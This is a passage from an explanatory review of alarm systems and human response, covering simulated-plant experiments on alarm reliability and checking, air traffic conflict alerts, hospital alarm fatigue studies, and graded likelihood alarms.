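Manzey and colleagues recommend that high-risk workplaces give operators a binding order to respond to every alarm, whatever its PPV, if misses are much worse than false alarms and nobody can check the alarm. They note that airline pilots already work this way with the TCAS collision-avoidance system, as do operators in most chemical control rooms. For alarms with a PPV above 50%, they suggest automating the response, since people would respond to nearly all of them anyway. That advice depends on how much harm an unneeded response does, which the experiment couldn't test. Participants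 responded with a single click, and an unneeded emergency shutdown can do far more damage than sending a good container for rework.

### When operators can check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could open an image of the container to see for certain whether it was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies. Manzey and colleagues expected students to check most at a PPV of 50%, where an alarm leaves the most uncertainty, and to ignore most alarms at 10%.

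Students at a PPV of 10% checked almost every alarm, although nine in ten checks found a good container. Nobody in the two lowest-PPV groups ignored 90% of alarms, and only two people ignored more than half. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 70%. At 90%, most students acted on many alarms without checking and checked the rest, and only four or five of the 16 acted on nearly all without checking.

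Students made the best decisions with the least reliable alarms. At a PPV of 10%, they checked before acting and so decided correctly on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%. They also accepted a one-in-ten chance of reworking a good container when the PPV was 90%, but not a one-in-ten chance of passing a faulty one when it was 10%, even though both mistakes lost the same number of points. Playing the part of a plant operator may have made misses feel worse than the point loss warranted. Manzey and colleagues also suggest a general bias towards action, in which people find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

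All this checking took time from other work. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less completed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour "over-checking", but by a rough count of the points, the checking was excessive only at a PPV of 10%, not at 30%. At 10%, a block contains about 42 alarms, and a student who ignored them all would be right about 90% of them. Being right about 98% instead gains about 13 points, but completing 14 fewer orders loses 21. At 30%, the gain is about 47 points, more than twice the loss.

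The other two experiments, with 60 students each, made checking harder. In the third, students had to inspect pressure as well as temperature, so a check took about 14 seconds. In the fourth, a check was as quick as in the second, but students had to exchange coolant in the plant's cooling systems as well as order supplies.

| Experiment | Time for a check | Other tasks | Ignored nearly all alarms at a PPV of 10% |
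|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no check possible | 1 | 7 of 12 |
| 2 | 8 s | 1 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 14 s | 1 | 1 of 12 |
| 4 | 8 s | 2 | 3 of 12 |

(For the third experiment, "nearly all" means more than 80% of alarms, and for the others at least 90%.)

Making each check take longer reduced checking only slightly, and by about the same amount at every PPV. Adding another task had a much larger effect. With the extra task, students ignored most alarms at a PPV of 10% and acted on most at 70% without checking, although they still checked most at 30% and 50%. They also watched less closely when the light was green. In the second experiment, lowering NPV from 98% to 93% raised the share of green lights that students checked from zero to about 40%. With the extra task, the same change raised it only to about 9%.

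Workload can therefore bring back the cry-wolf effect even when operators can check alarms against an image that is never wrong, as they could in these experiments. Few real workplaces provide such a check, and nobody yet knows how good one must be before people will bother to use it.

The experiments also bear on the dispute over whether false alarms reduce reliance. In the first, students left almost every green light alone when NPV was 86% or more, whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the alarms were true. That fits Meyer's view that PPV should not affect reliance. But Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the design wasn't a strict test, because PPV and NPV moved in opposite directions between the groups, as in Schuler's experiment.

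### What matching would do to the best threshold

The cost formula gave the detector with a d' of 2 a best threshold of 0.19 on the assumption that somebody acts on every alarm. Suppose instead that operators can't check and match probability exactly. They then respond to a share of true alarms equal to the PPV, so

share of dangers that get a response = hit rate × PPV

The table shows the result for the same 10,000 occasions, 100 of them dangerous.

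| Threshold | Alarms | Alarm's hits (of 100) | PPV, and share of alarms answered | Dangers that get a response (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 4,300 | 96 | 2.2% | 2 |
| 1.0 | 1,655 | 84 | 5.1% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 275 | 50 | 18% | 9 |
| 2.5 | 92 | 31 | 33% | 10 |
| 3.0 | 29 | 16 | 54% | 9 |

At a threshold of 0.19, the alarm detects 96 dangers and the operators respond to two of them. Raising the threshold to 2.5 makes the alarm miss more than two thirds of dangers, but the alarm and operators together catch five times as many as before, because operators believe a third of the alarms instead of one in 45. Raising it further reduces the number caught, because the additional misses outweigh the gain from operators believing more alarms.

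Even the best of these results, at a threshold of 2.5, is only slightly better than having no alarm. If a miss still counts as much as 500 false alarms, the total loss is about 45,000 at that threshold and 50,000 with no alarm. A machine that acts on its own alarms at a threshold of 0.19 has a total loss of 5,960. Choosing a better threshold therefore offsets little of the loss caused by the operators' response rule.

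The ranking of the thresholds depends heavily on the response rule, which is an assumption. Nobody in Manzey's experiments faced a PPV as low as 2%, and many of the students did not match. In each of the three groups with the lowest PPVs, one student in 11 or 12 responded to nearly every alarm. If one operator in 12 did so here and the rest matched, operators would respond to between 9 and 13 dangers at every threshold in the table, and a high threshold would lose almost all of its advantage. If all the operators ignored any alarm with a PPV below 50%, they would respond only at the threshold of 3.0.

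The best threshold depends on whether operators check the alarms. Operators who checked every alarm and always judged it correctly would catch all the dangers the alarm detected, which is 96 at a threshold of 0.19 and 31 at 2.5. A low threshold would then be better, if they had time for the checks. At eight seconds a check, the 4,300 alarms at 0.19 would take more than nine and a half hours, while the 275 alarms at 2.0 would take 37 minutes.

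### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect among professional air traffic controllers. They expected controllers to neglect true conflict alerts, or respond to them late, where false ones were common, because some accident analyses had blamed the effect in part for aircraft collisions and studies in health care had linked false alarms to neglect. They examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts from US en route centres. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres.

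Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, the researchers' conference paper from the same year on 497 alerts at five facilities, also reports that a higher false-alert rate was not associated with more losses of separation. They concluded there that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent".

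The main reason is probably that controllers seldom need the alert to tell them about a conflict. They watch the same aircraft on radar, and both papers report that they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The earlier FAA study found that they had done so in two thirds of the cases where they responded. In such cases, an unanswered alert is not a sign of neglect, because the controller has already acted. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that 31% of conflict alerts in en route centres and 36% in terminal facilities were so brief that the controller must have resolved the situation beforehand, or it had resolved itself.

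In the terms of Manzey's experiments, controllers have a check that takes only a glance, and they make it continually. FAA procedures also require them to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action", so they may decide that no action is needed but may not ignore the alert. Controllers can often see why a false alert appeared, such as when two aircraft were converging before one of them turned. The drivers in Lees and Lee's study kept their trust in alarms of that kind.

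The result also conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it seems to. A false-alert rate of 28% to 58% means a PPV of 42% to 72%. Getty's participants mostly responded promptly in that range, and Manzey's students, once they could check, ignored few alarms at PPVs of 50% and 70%. The alerts were often false by the standards of air traffic control, but less often than in the experiments in which people stopped responding. Comparing centres would also not reveal a slight drop in controllers' attentiveness to alerts if it had happened at all five facilities.

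Some control centres have far worse alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system for the upper airspace of West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them false, so the PPV was 0.6%. Without other evidence, ignoring such an alert would be rational only if a miss were less than about 157 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems unlikely when a miss could mean a collision between airliners. The American findings may not apply to controllers who receive alerts like these.

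Even in the American data, Wickens and colleagues found that when conflicts were hard to visualise, controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with its alerts less. This is worrying because an alert can add most when the controller's own view of the traffic helps least. The researchers saw no need for substantial changes to the alert's algorithm, but suggested that designers could adapt the system to deal with these conflicts.

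## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

An air traffic controller can judge many alerts at a glance, but a nurse in intensive care may have to cross the ward to find out why a monitor is sounding, and others may sound before she gets there. Hospitals call the resulting decline in response alarm fatigue. Stirner, Rester and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses*, quote a common definition from a 2013 article by Sendelbach and Funk: "sensory overload when clinicians are exposed to an excessive number of alarms", which can desensitise them and lead them to miss alarms. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, instead define it by behaviour, as slower and less frequent responses.

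A slow response can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What causes the slow response | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Most alarms have proved false | A higher PPV, even with as many alarms |
| Sensory habituation | The same sound keeps repeating | A different sound |
| Overload | The nurse has more work than time | More staff or fewer other tasks |
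| Alarm fatigue in the strict sense | Too many alarms, true or false | Fewer alarms, even at the same PPV |

On a ward these causes usually occur together, because an unstable patient produces more alarms and more work. Zhu and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses in China, who described most of these causes. One silenced any alarm that had been sounding for days, and another compared the effect to building up a tolerance. A third had seen new nurses fail to notice an alarm right beside them. Fatigue can't explain this, since new nurses have heard the fewest alarms. Zhu and colleagues conclude that mental overload is the immediate trigger, but interviews can't show how much each cause contributes.

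*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only two studies that tested whether nurses respond more slowly after more alarms. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to reach the others. Exposure to false alarms made no detectable difference, which fits alarm fatigue or overload better than the cry-wolf effect. In a children's hospital, response times rose with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action. That could be a cry-wolf effect, but a nurse with many such alarms also has many alarms in total and is probably busier.

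*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, a newer Swedish study of three hospitals, found that staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them, especially level 2 alarms. The median confirmation time was 11 seconds for level 1 clinical alarms and 132 seconds for level 2. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour at level 1, and for every 4.8 at level 2. At the two larger hospitals, which had about 120 alarms an hour, doubling the number would therefore add about one second at level 1 and 25 seconds at level 2. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to level 1 alarms by letting level 2 alarms wait, which is a sensible way to handle overload.

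### Questionnaires, response times and response rates

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how closely it follows the number of alarms. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, gave 70 nurses at a German university hospital a questionnaire asking how they felt about alarms. The average score was 17.7 out of 36, and scores ranged from 5 to 28. If exposure to alarms caused the fatigue, nurses who worked more than eight days a month should have scored higher than those who worked fewer. The study found no significant difference, although with so few nurses it could have missed a modest one.

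Response rates depend heavily on what counts as a response. An Israeli study described below counted a nurse as having responded if she silenced the alarm from the nurses' station or just looked up. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed silencing an alarm without investigating it as an ineffective response. By that standard, nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received the manual and 47% afterwards. Paine and colleagues list one study in which nurses responded to 93% of alarms and another in which they responded to 47%.

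Not responding to an alarm can also be correct, as it often was for the air traffic controllers. Many alarms stop before anyone could reach the bed, and an experienced nurse may know from the sound and the patient's history that she doesn't need to go. A low response rate is evidence of danger only if some of the unanswered alarms needed a response.

Measures of how nurses respond to alarms miss some of the effects on the nurses themselves. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 nurses for *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, and the nurses described alarm sounds that stayed with them after their shifts. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites earlier research in which 75% to 79% of intensive-care nurses had alarm-related stress and sleep problems. The cost of a false alarm, C_FA, should include these effects even if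 every nurse still answers promptly. Yet in *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments*, 68% of staff said that the monitors had been helpful at the time of the survey, and only 18% said that the monitors had disturbed them.

### How many alarms there are

The largest early count of alarms comes from *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014), which recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco. Its rules for judging asystole alarms appeared at the start. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* gives recent figures for blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit.

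| Place | Alarms | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Five adult intensive care units, San Francisco, March 2013 | 381,560 audible | 187 per occupied bed per day |
| Three emergency departments, Sweden, October and November 2023 | 396,011, of which 85% were technical | 45 to 104 per monitor per day |
| Newborn unit, Kenya | 565,413, of which 44% were audible | 9 audible and 12 visual alarms per baby per hour |

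(The Swedish range adds each hospital's median numbers of technical and clinical alarms, and the Kenyan frequencies are also medians.)

These figures are hard to compare because each study counted different things. The San Francisco monitors also displayed more than two million silent text messages. If those count as alarms, the rate rises from 187 to about 1,250 per bed per day. Technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor, signal an equipment fault rather than a change in the patient's condition.

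Drew and colleagues also checked how many alarms were true, but only for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 of these alarms, using rules similar to those for asystole, and judged 88.8% of them false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. Pairs of the scientists agreed on 95% of a sample of 300 alarms.

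The 88.8% figure applies only to the alarms the nurses examined, which were about 3% of the audible alarms in the study. One patient, whose heartbeat produced unusually small spikes in most leads, accounted for 45% of the examined alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

### Where "72% to 99%" comes from

Articles on alarm fatigue often repeat that 72% to 99% of alarms are false. *Alarm Problems Can Contribute to Deaths and Injuries*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, applies this range to hospital alarms in general. It cites a 2013 article by Sendelbach and Funk in a journal of the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses. Sendelbach and Funk took the range from earlier research.

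The percentages, and what they measure, change as authors repeat them. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that 86% to 99.5% of alarms are false, while *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* reports that 85% to 99% are "either false or clinically insignificant". Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and Poncette (2023) write that up to 99% are either false or non-actionable (nuisance alarms).

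Paine and colleagues traced such figures to individual studies and counted both kinds together because the studies judged validity so differently. In some, the patient's nurse decided whether an alarm mattered, while others used video and independent experts. The share of alarms that needed action ranged from below 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, 3% to 13% in children's intensive care, and 20% to 36% on adult wards. Paine and colleagues write in the review's discussion section that 74% to 99% of alarms were not actionable, but on adult wards the share was as low as 64%.

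The upper end comes partly from unusual cases. In one study of emergency patients with chest pain and a low risk of heart trouble, 0.2% of alarms needed action. Of Drew's 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, only 12 (0.3%) were for a true episode lasting at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. By this measure, a correct alarm for a 20-second episode is among the 99.7% that needed no action, although the San Francisco hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology wanted an alarm for any episode of 10 seconds or more.

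Most monitor alarms in these studies were therefore unnecessary, but the range does not measure how often monitors are wrong or how many emergencies were missed.

### Deaths and injuries

In 2010 a patient at a prominent American hospital died after a cardiac arrest. Several low-heart-rate alarms had preceded the arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues report that federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they said had contributed to the death. That inference is reasonable, but staff may also not recall an alarm because they were busy elsewhere or out of earshot.

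Zhu and colleagues cite 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012 to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Patients died in 80 of them. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, cite a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figure of more than 500 alarm-related deaths over five years. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* says that both the Joint Commission and the FDA attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue.

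"Alarm-related" is a much wider category than alarm fatigue, because an alarm can also fail, have the wrong limit, or be switched off. A nurse in Zhu's interviews described a patient whose blood pressure fell unnoticed because somebody had silenced the alarm. That person may have been fatigued by alarms, or may have found this one distracting during a procedure. Events are also underreported, by a factor of up to ten according to Zhu and colleagues, and hospitals are more likely to report a death than a near miss. The reported totals therefore can't give a rate of harm.

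A death after an alarm does not show that a faster response would have prevented it. In San Francisco, six patients had ventricular tachycardia that lasted at least 30 seconds, and five of them died. Three of the five had asked not to be resuscitated, and the other two died despite full resuscitation attempts. Paine and colleagues conclude that the case for treating alarms as a national safety priority rests largely on anecdotes, incident databases and small studies. Alarm fatigue has probably contributed to some deaths, but nobody knows how many.

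### Wider limits, individual limits and delays

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to widen a monitor's alarm limits. Paine and colleagues describe a 1997 randomised trial among patients recovering from surgery, in which the oxygen alarm was set to sound when saturation fell below either 85% or the usual 90%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but the incidence of true low oxygen lasting more than a minute was 6%, compared with 2% at the usual limit. Lowering the limit had only moved the monitor along its ROC curve. The earlier alarms at 90% had evidently prompted staff to act before some patients' oxygen had been low for that long.

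Setting alarm limits for each patient can avoid some of this trade-off because the limits then use information about that patient. One San Francisco patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the standard limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A limit of 150 would have removed most of the heart-rate alarms while still detecting a marked change. For someone with a resting rate of 70, the same limit could delay a useful warning. Balzer and colleagues note that staff commonly leave limits at the manufacturer's settings or keep those of the previous shift.

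Waiting a few seconds before sounding an alarm prevents alarms for changes that correct themselves. In the Kenyan unit, 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have cut alarms by 70%, but the analysis did not include patient outcomes. In the 1997 trial, a simulated 15-second delay reduced alarms about as much as the lower oxygen limit did, but it would have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

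How long a monitor can safely delay an alarm depends on the danger. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, not counting one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 25 episodes lasted 10 seconds or more, so a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of these alarms. A 30-second delay would have left only the alarms for the 12 life-threatening episodes, but it would also have delayed help by half a minute for patients in cardiac arrest.

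Hospitals can also turn off the sound for some conditions. The San Francisco hospital silenced its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment according to guidelines. It expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. Another hospital gave the same alarm its highest priority so that nurses would deal with it immediately. That hospital also widened its alarm limits, and together its changes cut audible alarms by 89%.

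### Better electrodes and better use of the signal

Hospitals have also tried to improve the signal itself. A randomised trial in Paine and colleagues' review found that disposable ECG wires produced 29% fewer alarms for lost or disconnected signals than reusable ones, with no adverse outcomes, but did not reduce alarms caused by interference in the trace. A before-and-after study of changing electrodes daily found 46% fewer alarms per bed, but didn't test whether the fall could be due to chance.

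Electrodes are probably not the main cause of false rhythm alarms, since Drew and colleagues rated the signal as poor in only 9% of them. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one of the seven leads clearly showed heartbeats that the software did not use. Software that examined every lead could have rejected many of these alarms without a delay or a wider limit.

### Letting nurses set the limits

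In many Israeli hospitals, only doctors may set the limits at which a monitor alarm sounds, although nurses spend far more time at the bedside. Ron and colleagues studied a change at Assuta Ashdod University Hospital, which trained nurses in its adult and children's intensive care units and let them set the limits. Pairs of nursing students watched the units in half-hour sessions and recorded 435 alarms in mid-2022 and 288 in March 2024. The main outcome was the share of monitor alarms that drew any visible reaction from staff.

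| Response rate | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's unit, monitor alarms | 65% | 69% | 0.63 |
| Adult unit, monitor alarms | 64% | 45% | 0.012 |
| Adult unit, ventilator alarms | 32% | 88% | 0.003 |

The study's abstract nevertheless reports that the adult unit's response rate to monitor alarms was unchanged at 50%. That figure seems to include ventilator alarms, which bring the totals to about 103 responses to 204 alarms before the policy and 42 to 86 after it. Nurses had gained no authority over ventilator limits, and the 88% is based on eight alarms. For the alarms that the policy covered, the adult unit's response rate fell by almost a third.

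It's hard to attribute either the fall or the small rise in the children's unit to the policy. Only 17% of nurses in the adult unit said they regularly set limits afterwards, up from 10%, so few nurses there had adopted the change. The study had no control group and did not record how ill the patients were, and a war began in the 18 months between the two sets of observations. If nurses had removed the least useful alarms, the response rate should have risen, but a drop could also mean they had learned which alarms to ignore.

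The surveys are also hard to interpret. The share of respondents who agreed that sensitivity to alarms declines over time rose from 29% to 43% in the adult unit and from 17% to 30% in the children's unit. Ron and colleagues suggest that training may have made staff more aware of the problem. They may be right, but if a rise in reported fatigue can be read as greater awareness and a fall as success, the survey can't show that the policy failed. Only 33 people answered before the change and 24 after it. The analysis of response times also excluded responses that took longer than 20 seconds, which are the kind that alarm fatigue should produce.

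Other attempts to reduce alarm fatigue have similar weaknesses. Stirner and colleagues found 17 studies in intensive care, only one of them a randomised trial. In that trial, about half of 93 nurses in China received alarm training, and a questionnaire showed a significant reduction in fatigue. Stirner and colleagues credit 12 of the 17 studies with reducing alarm fatigue, but by their own classification seven of these measured only contributing factors, such as alarm counts or noise. The number of alarms rose in three studies.

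### Fewer alarms and patient safety

Some hospitals have greatly reduced alarms without any recorded increase in harm. On one children's ward in Paine's review, alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day as staff made several changes, including replacing electrodes daily and removing monitors earlier. The ward reported no missed cases of acute deterioration, and the hospital with the 89% reduction reported no increase in adverse events. Both studies compared periods before and after several simultaneous changes, so they can't show which change helped or rule out other causes.

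Only five of the eight intervention studies in the review measured safety, and those five may have been too small to detect rare harm. If a study finds no missed emergencies among 300 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper 95% confidence limit. The 1997 trial could detect a difference partly because a minute of low oxygen is much more common than a death, but the harm from such a minute is less certain.

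The most encouraging patient outcomes come from a hospital that monitored more patients. It gave every patient on a ward an oxygen monitor, with wide alarm limits and a delay before the alarm sounded, and had about four alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The study compared the ward with others over the same period, so a hospital-wide improvement is a less likely explanation. But the benefit may have come from the extra monitoring, and the study has no alarm count from before the change, so it can't show that reducing alarms made patients safer.

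## Alarms that say how likely the danger is

Wider limits and longer delays spare nurses many false alarms, but they also remove or postpone some true ones. A likelihood alarm system keeps all the alarms but grades them, so that people can tell a probable emergency from a possible one. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people who monitored a display while doing other work.

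A yes-or-no alarm discards much of the detector's evidence. A reading just above the threshold and one far above it set off the same sound, although the second is much more likely to mean danger. A likelihood alarm has at least two thresholds and gives a different signal when a reading passes the higher one, such as a red light instead of a yellow one.

### How a second threshold sorts the alarms

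In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk used the same simulated chemical plant as Manzey and colleagues. A detector checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. It had a d' of 1.7 and a low threshold, so it gave 68 alarms. The researchers presented these alarms in three ways.

| Version | Signal | Number | Faulty containers | PPV |
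|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Red | 68 | 29 | 43% |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 18% |

All three versions miss the same single faulty container. In the two-grade version, 29% of containers with a yellow light are faulty, almost the same as the share among all containers, so a yellow light leaves the operator about as uncertain as having no alarm. The red and green lights are more informative, since 88% of containers with a red light are faulty and only about 3% of those with a green light are.

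Suppose a needless repair is as bad as letting a faulty container through, and the operator can't check the containers. Fewer than half of the yes-or-no alarm's warnings are true, so the operator should ignore them, and all 30 faulty containers get through. With two grades, the operator should repair the 16 red containers and leave the rest, which results in 2 needless repairs and 16 missed faults, or 18 errors in total. A third grade can't reduce that number, because an amber container is as likely to be sound as faulty.

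Grades can also help when workload varies. The nurse with time for only 1,000 checks did best with a threshold of 1.32. If the alarm also had the lower threshold of 0.19, she could check only the stronger alarms on a busy day and would find 75 of the 100 dangers. On a day when she had time to check every alarm, she would find 96.

### Experiments with graded alarms

In the original study, participants tracked a target with a joystick while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automated monitor gave them either a yes-or-no alert or one of four likelihood levels, in speech or on the screen. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily take up more attention. Schuler reports that the likelihood alarms did better than the yes-or-no ones only when the tracking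 task was difficult, and that the roughly 8,000 trials came from just six students.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared the yes-or-no and two-grade alarms in the simulated plant, with 60 participants in four groups. Participants also had to order supplies, and half of them could open an image to check a container.

| Response | Yes-or-no alarm | Red, two grades | Yellow, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
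| Repaired, when no check was possible | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked, when a check was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Repaired without checking, when a check was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |

Participants with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions when they didn't have the image. When they had it, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, because they checked most of the doubtful containers. Participants with the graded alarm completed more orders in both conditions, so when people could check, the grades saved them time but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

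In the later experiment, 44 students each used one of the three versions in the table of containers, and none could check. Wiczorek and colleagues found that wrong decisions fell with each added grade. The errors below are calculated from the students' average response rates.

| Version | Signals answered | Needless repairs | Missed faults | d' of alarm and student together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
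| Yes-or-no | 38 of 68 | 22 | 14 | 0.6 |
| Two grades | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Three grades | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 10 | 1.6 |

Only the fall in needless repairs was statistically significant. The combined d' rose a good deal but stayed below the alarm's own 1.7, because the students had no evidence of their own about the containers. They had wasted most of the detector's sensitivity by answering some yes-or-no alarms and ignoring others at random, and the grades let them recover it. This time the grades did not help them complete more orders.

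The students with three grades answered most red and amber signals and almost no yellow ones, much as if they had a yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the threshold, not the number of grades, explained the improvement. Their laboratory later tested this by giving some of 60 new students a yes-or-no alarm set at the middle threshold, with a PPV of 69%. These students had higher combined sensitivity and missed fewer faults than those with the original yes-or-no alarm or either graded one, even though their alarm itself missed more faults than the others did. They answered its alarms so consistently that they all made the same number of errors.

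This result weakens the case for likelihood alarms when people can't check and both errors are equally harmful, because a designer can then get the same benefit, or a larger one, by raising a single threshold. It applies less to workplaces where people can check, because the weaker alarms may still lead them to real faults.

### When people have evidence of their own

Operators who can also see some of the evidence themselves might combine it with information about how strong the alarm's evidence is. The participants who judged orange and blue dots did not measurably benefit from seeing the strength of the aid's evidence. Yet the models that Bartlett and McCarley compared suggest that ideal use of this information would have raised d' by about 0.3 more than ideal use of the aid's yes-or-no answers. Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* reports that changing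 how the display presented the aid's judgements didn't help either. People who give too little weight to an aid's yes-or-no answer would probably benefit little from a more detailed one.

Schuler also describes an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in which participants used a visual likelihood display to look for enemy submarines. The display changed where they looked and how readily they reported a submarine, but it did not improve their sensitivity. The experiment may not be a fair test of graded alarms, because its title refers to "probability of detection", which in sonar usually means the chance of detecting a submarine that is present. An operator deciding whether to believe an alarm needs the PPV rather than this hit rate.

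Some graded alerts show how urgent a danger is instead of how likely. Wickens and Colcombe tested conflict alerts graded by the distance between aircraft, and pilots did no better with them than with yes-or-no alerts. The pilots may have learned little from the distance about whether an alert was true.

### Grades, reliability figures and raw data

People sometimes confuse likelihood alarms with two other kinds of help, a general statement of the system's reliability and access to the raw data.

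| What the operator receives | Example | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| A reliability figure | "Two thirds of alarms are true" | How readily the operator responds to alarms in general |
| A grade for each event | A red or a yellow light | Which alarms the operator responds to |
| The raw data | The camera image behind the alarm | The operator's own evidence about this event |

A reliability figure is the same for every alarm, so it can only correct an operator's overall trust in the alarms, not help them tell true alarms from false ones. A grade separates strong alarms from weak ones, but it adds no information beyond what the detector already had. Checking the raw data takes time, but it can reveal a mistake that the detector made with full confidence.

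Schuler's dissertation contains two studies of "likelihood information." Both used the drone task described earlier and gave people reliability figures for a yes-or-no alarm, so they don't test graded alarms.

The first study reanalysed data from an experiment by Du, Huang and Yang (2020). Sixty participants worked with an aid that was right 74% of the time and one that was right 90% of the time, for 50 trials each. Before they started, they learned the aid's record in one of three forms. The table shows results from the second half of the trials with the weaker aid.

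| What participants learned | Silences accepted without a check | Tracking score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is right 74% of the time | 49% | 164 | 101 |
| 54% of its alarms and 92% of its silences are correct (PPV and NPV) | 85% | 175 | 103 |
| It detects 87% of threats and is silent on 69% of safe trials (hit and correct-rejection rates) | 36% | 154 | 102 |

All three groups had the same aid, and when it stayed silent, there was no threat 92% of the time. Participants who knew this figure checked far less and spent the time on tracking. Their detection scores were hardly any higher, so the benefit was mainly that it freed their attention. Participants who learned the hit and correct-rejection rates could have worked out the NPV only if they also knew how often threats occurred, which nobody had told them. Some may have read the 69% as the share of silences they could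 trust, which would explain why they checked so often.

Even experts find this conversion hard. Schuler cites a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in which 48 physicians estimated how likely a disease was after a positive test. They were right in 10% of cases when given the information as probabilities, and in 46% when given it as counts of people.

The second study therefore also tested frequencies. One group of 26 learned the PPV and NPV as percentages, another as frequencies, and a third received no information in advance. All three groups worked for 100 trials with an aid that had a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%.

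| Accepted without a check | Trials 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms, no information | 33% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| Alarms, percentages | 30% | 40% | 57% | 57% |
| Alarms, frequencies | 27% | 46% | 56% | 55% |
| Silences, no information | 28% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Silences, percentages | 29% | 39% | 50% | 51% |
| Silences, frequencies | 48% | 52% | 57% | 54% |

Informed participants settled into a pattern by the third quarter, while uninformed participants were still changing their behavior in the last quarter. Schuler concludes that the information made people adjust slightly faster. The averages fit that conclusion, but Schuler doesn't report a test of the difference in speed, and the data for the uninformed group came from an earlier experiment. Total scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

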